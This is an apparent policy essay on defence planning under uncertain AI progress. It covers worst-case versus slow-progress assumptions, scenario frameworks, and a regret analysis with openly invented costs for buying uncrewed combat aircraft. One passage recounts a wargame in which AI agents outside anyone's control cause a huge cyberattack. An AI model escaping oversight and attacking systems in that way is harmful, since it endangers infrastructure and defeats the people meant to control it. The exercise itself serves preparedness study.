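*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates what a defence ministry could lose by underestimating AI. It describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, putting it about fifty years beyond what planners could have expected by the time the newest American missile submarines retire in the 2080s. Those submarines deter an attack only while an enemy can't find them.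 The tenfold figure is an assumption, and OpenAI sells AI, but even a threefold speed-up would be a serious problem for submarines that have to stay hidden for that long.

The case against assuming the worst rests on the record of weapons ordered before their technology was ready. The Pentagon has a fast route for new weapons that is supposed to take five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Nine programmes that started with several such technologies made only limited progress in maturing them, and programmes are leaving the route with nothing that troops can use. GAO recommended that these programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO's evidence shows that a ministry often expects technology to be ready sooner than it is, but it covers weapons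 of all kinds, from missiles to satellites, and does not show that AI in particular will be late.

The best reply from Chorev and Predd's side is that the two mistakes are not equally bad. An air force that buys aircraft too early wastes money, while one that meets a far better enemy may lose a war. Much of what they ask for also takes little effort, since a few people can write a contingency plan without committing anyone to buy anything.

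The sceptics' best reply is that the worst case for one part of a defence plan can be the best case for another. Threat assessments have to allow for the enemy's AI improving quickly, while the main danger for a weapons programme is that the software it depends on arrives late. A ministry that treats fast progress as its worst case and orders weapons accordingly is therefore assuming the best case for its own suppliers.

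Both replies are right, and they are compatible. A cautious ministry would assume fast progress when judging what enemies might do, and slow progress when deciding what its own equipment must be able to work without. Both assumptions can come true at once, for instance if American developers withhold their best models from allies while Chinese developers catch up. Zhuo and colleagues are writing about software, which defenders can change in weeks, so defenders lose little by preparing for an attacker who never appears. The sceptics have ships and aircraft in mind. Combining the two assumptions can become expensive, because a ministry that always assumes its enemies have the best AI will never think it has bought enough.

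Sullivan and Feldman offer a way to reduce that cost. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The combinations of answers give eight possible worlds. A government should choose the world it thinks most likely and test each policy against it. It should then check which policies would also work in the most dangerous worlds, which it could reverse, and which would do damage if it had chosen wrongly. Intelligence agencies would track the three questions and revise the odds.

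The framework's reversibility test is its most useful part for defence, because it distinguishes commitments that are easy to undo, such as a software licence, from those that are hard to undo, such as a submarine. The framework is weaker on slowdowns because it puts every case of AI levelling off in one category, whatever the cause. The comparison above suggests that the cause determines how much warning a ministry gets and whether its rivals slow down too.

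### When progress resumes

In its scenarios, the UK Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make sudden breakthroughs more likely to catch institutions by surprise later. If existing designs reach their limits, developers will keep looking for new ones, and may find some that depend less on scale. Organisations would have had more time to prepare, but might not have used it.

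The field has been through slow progress before, and anyone who judged neural networks by their results in 2006 would have been badly wrong about them by 2012. Pruet and colleagues recall that in 2006 researchers still found it very difficult to train networks with more than two hidden layers, the layers between a network's input and its output. Six years later, a team at the University of Toronto trained one with eight layers that clearly beat the best existing systems at recognising images.

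How quickly progress resumed would depend on what had caused the slowdown. After a crash or a war, it would pick up gradually as new data centres and chip factories opened. If progress had stalled at a technical ceiling, a new method could restart it within months, because the chips to exploit that method would already exist. If the world's stock of AI chips grew by only half each year during a three-year stall, it would end up 3.4 times as large, and developers could use much of it for the new method at once. Withheld models could bring the most abrupt change, because the better models would already be finished.

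A slow period doesn't make a breakthrough less likely in the following year, but ministries tend to cut the budget for watching a technology when it stops making news. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10% in each year of a stall, it is still 10% after two quiet years, and the chance of at least one over five years is 41%. A team of 40 analysts at $300,000 each a year would cost $60 million over the five years. With an even chance of spotting a breakthrough early, the team would pay for itself if early warning saved the ministry about $300 million.

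The analysts would have to rely less on satellites and more on technical papers and researchers' movements, because a breakthrough that needed less compute might come from a few dozen people in an ordinary office. They would also need colleagues, paid for from the research budget, who could reproduce a surprising result within weeks. A defence laboratory that had closed its AI group during the stall could read about a new method but would have trouble judging whether it worked.

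Testing would need a reserve procedure too, because the year-long tests that a stall allows would be far too slow once progress resumed.

### A ten-year programme for uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is making such a decision now with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it ordered the first production models from General Atomics and Anduril, and it wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. An Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* would not give the price but said it met the goal of a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, or less than about $30 million each. Both types have fired a missile at a digital target, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General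 Atomics* (2026).

Suppose a smaller air force plans to buy 100 similar aircraft between 2027 and 2037 for $3 billion. The aircraft can already follow a fighter pilot's directions. The air force assumes that by 2032 software updates will let them fly whole missions with very little direction, so that it can retire two squadrons of old crewed fighters. It has three options. All the costs below are invented.

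- **Commit.** It orders all 100 aircraft now, with the manufacturer's own software and computers, and retires both squadrons in 2032. If the software is late, it rents crewed fighters from an ally for $600 million a year. Changing to another company's software costs $1 billion, because every aircraft needs a new computer. If the software never arrives, the aircraft lose $2 billion of their value.
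- **Delay.** It keeps both squadrons and orders the new aircraft only when the software has proved itself. They then take three years to arrive and cost $600 million more in total. Keeping the old fighters flying costs $300 million a year after 2032.
- **Build in replaceable software and crewed fallbacks.** It orders now, but pays $300 million extra for larger computers and software that any company can replace, and another $300 million to keep one crewed squadron. Its pilots can direct the uncrewed aircraft if the software is late, so each late year costs only $200 million. Testing another company's software costs $100 million. If better software never arrives, the aircraft lose $1 billion of their value.

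The table shows how many billions of dollars each option wastes or spends on stopgaps. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the option costs than the cheapest one in the same row.

| What happens | Software ready | Commit | Delay | Replaceable software and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | 2032 | 0 (0) | 1.5 (1.5) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| Technical ceiling | Not by 2037 | 5.0 (3.5) | 1.5 (0) | 2.6 (1.1) |
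| Slower growth in compute | 2034 | 1.2 (0.2) | 2.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (0) |
| Collapse in investment | 2034, from a new supplier | 2.2 (1.1) | 2.1 (1.0) | 1.1 (0) |
| War over Taiwan | 2035 | 1.8 (0.6) | 2.4 (1.2) | 1.2 (0) |
| Law or agreement | 2033 | 0.6 (0) | 1.8 (1.2) | 0.8 (0.2) |
| Withheld models | 2034, from a new supplier | 3.4 (2.3) | 2.1 (1.0) | 1.1 (0) |
| **Largest regret** | | **3.5** | **1.5** | **1.1** |

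If AI hits a technical ceiling, for example, an air force that had committed would rent fighters for five years for $3 billion and lose $2 billion on the aircraft. One that had delayed would spend $1.5 billion on its old fighters. The regret is the difference, $3.5 billion. If models are withheld, the outcome is nearly as bad for an air force that commits, because it can't start changing the computers until it sees the new software in 2034, and the work then takes two years.

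Replaceable software with crewed fallbacks has the smallest worst-case regret, at $1.1 billion, and is the cheapest option in four of the seven rows. Delay is cheapest only if AI reaches a technical ceiling. The war row understates the harm of delay, because an air force that had delayed would have none of the new aircraft when the fighting started, and money is a poor measure of that harm.

The result depends heavily on two of the invented figures. Delay would have the smallest worst-case regret if the larger computers, replaceable software and extra squadron cost more than $1 billion in total, instead of the assumed $600 million, or if the aircraft lost more than $1.4 billion of their value when better software never came. The air force should therefore find out how useful the aircraft are with their current software before it orders anything. If they are nearly useless without better software,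 it should wait.

Choosing the smallest worst-case regret also ignores how likely each row is. If continued progress and a technical ceiling were the only possibilities, an air force that put the chance of a ceiling below 20% would save money on average by committing. Ministries that trust their forecasts may prefer to weigh the rows by probability, but the record of AI forecasts since 2022 gives them little reason for that trust.

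The American programme is close to the third option. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes the autonomy as "software sold separately". The government owns the technical standard that connects software to aircraft, and six companies may supply the software. The Air Force pays the full licence fee only if the people flying with the software find it useful. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the Air Force had put government-owned software into both prototypes by February. The crewed fighters that the drones accompany are the fallback.

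The arrangement has gaps. The Air Force plans to name one main software supplier by summer 2027, and the losing companies may not keep good teams together for years without orders. The agreement with the six companies lasts six years, much less than the life of an aircraft. A standard that lets software move between aircraft does not make an old computer faster. GAO found that most of the other programmes it reviewed also use or plan to use designs with replaceable parts.

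The software that flies these aircraft is specialised and much smaller than a frontier model. A slowdown at the frontier would affect it mainly through the AI tools that engineers use to write and test it, so the delays in the table may be too long. But the aircraft still depend on software updates. After a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off in April, the type stayed grounded for about six weeks until the company had a software fix.

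### Measures that help in most pathways

RAND researchers call investments "no regret" if they bring benefits whether or not a particular risk materialises. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that governments have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Few measures are literally free of regret, because they all cost something, but several would be worth having in almost any slowdown and also if AI progress continued.

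The right to replace software is one, for the reasons given in the aircraft example. Another is a second model, installed on the ministry's own machines and tested regularly. It would keep headquarters working if a supplier went bankrupt, served the Pentagon first in a war, or refused a request. A ministry should also record its sensor data now and keep enough skilled people to check what AI agents produce, because every pathway delays the day when agents can work unsupervised, though withheld models delay it only for those without access.

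Cyber defence belongs on the list because existing models are dangerous. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that AI frozen at its 2026 level would still transform the world as people put it to use, much as electricity did, and they recommend stronger cyber defences even for a stall. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reached similar conclusions from a very different scenario. In four exercises, people playing the US president's senior security advisers responded to a huge cyberattack and learned halfway through that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. They wanted analysts who could examine an unfamiliar AI system quickly, backup communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. The results are only suggestive, because each exercise had at most 16 players and all four used the same story. But the players' first problem was not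 knowing who was attacking them, and they would have had the same problem if criminals had used an ordinary open-weight model.

Training also helps in every pathway. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well those forces absorb it.

Other measures pay off mainly in one pathway:

- Research on alternatives to present methods helps at a technical ceiling.
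- Reserved computing capacity, with a right to more in an emergency, helps in a shortage of compute.
- A copy of a supplier's model weights, held by a trusted third party, helps if the supplier fails in a crash.
- Stocks of spare chips and gallium help in a war over Taiwan.
- Trained inspectors, and a clause that suspends the limits if a rival gets too close, help under a law or agreement.
- Cleared staff who can examine unreleased models help when developers withhold them.

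A ministry should usually buy these after the general measures, in the order the signposts indicate. It should buy the spare chips without waiting, because a blockade could begin within days and nobody would be selling chips by then. A small navy could buy enough for three years for about $12 million, less than half the price of one uncrewed jet.
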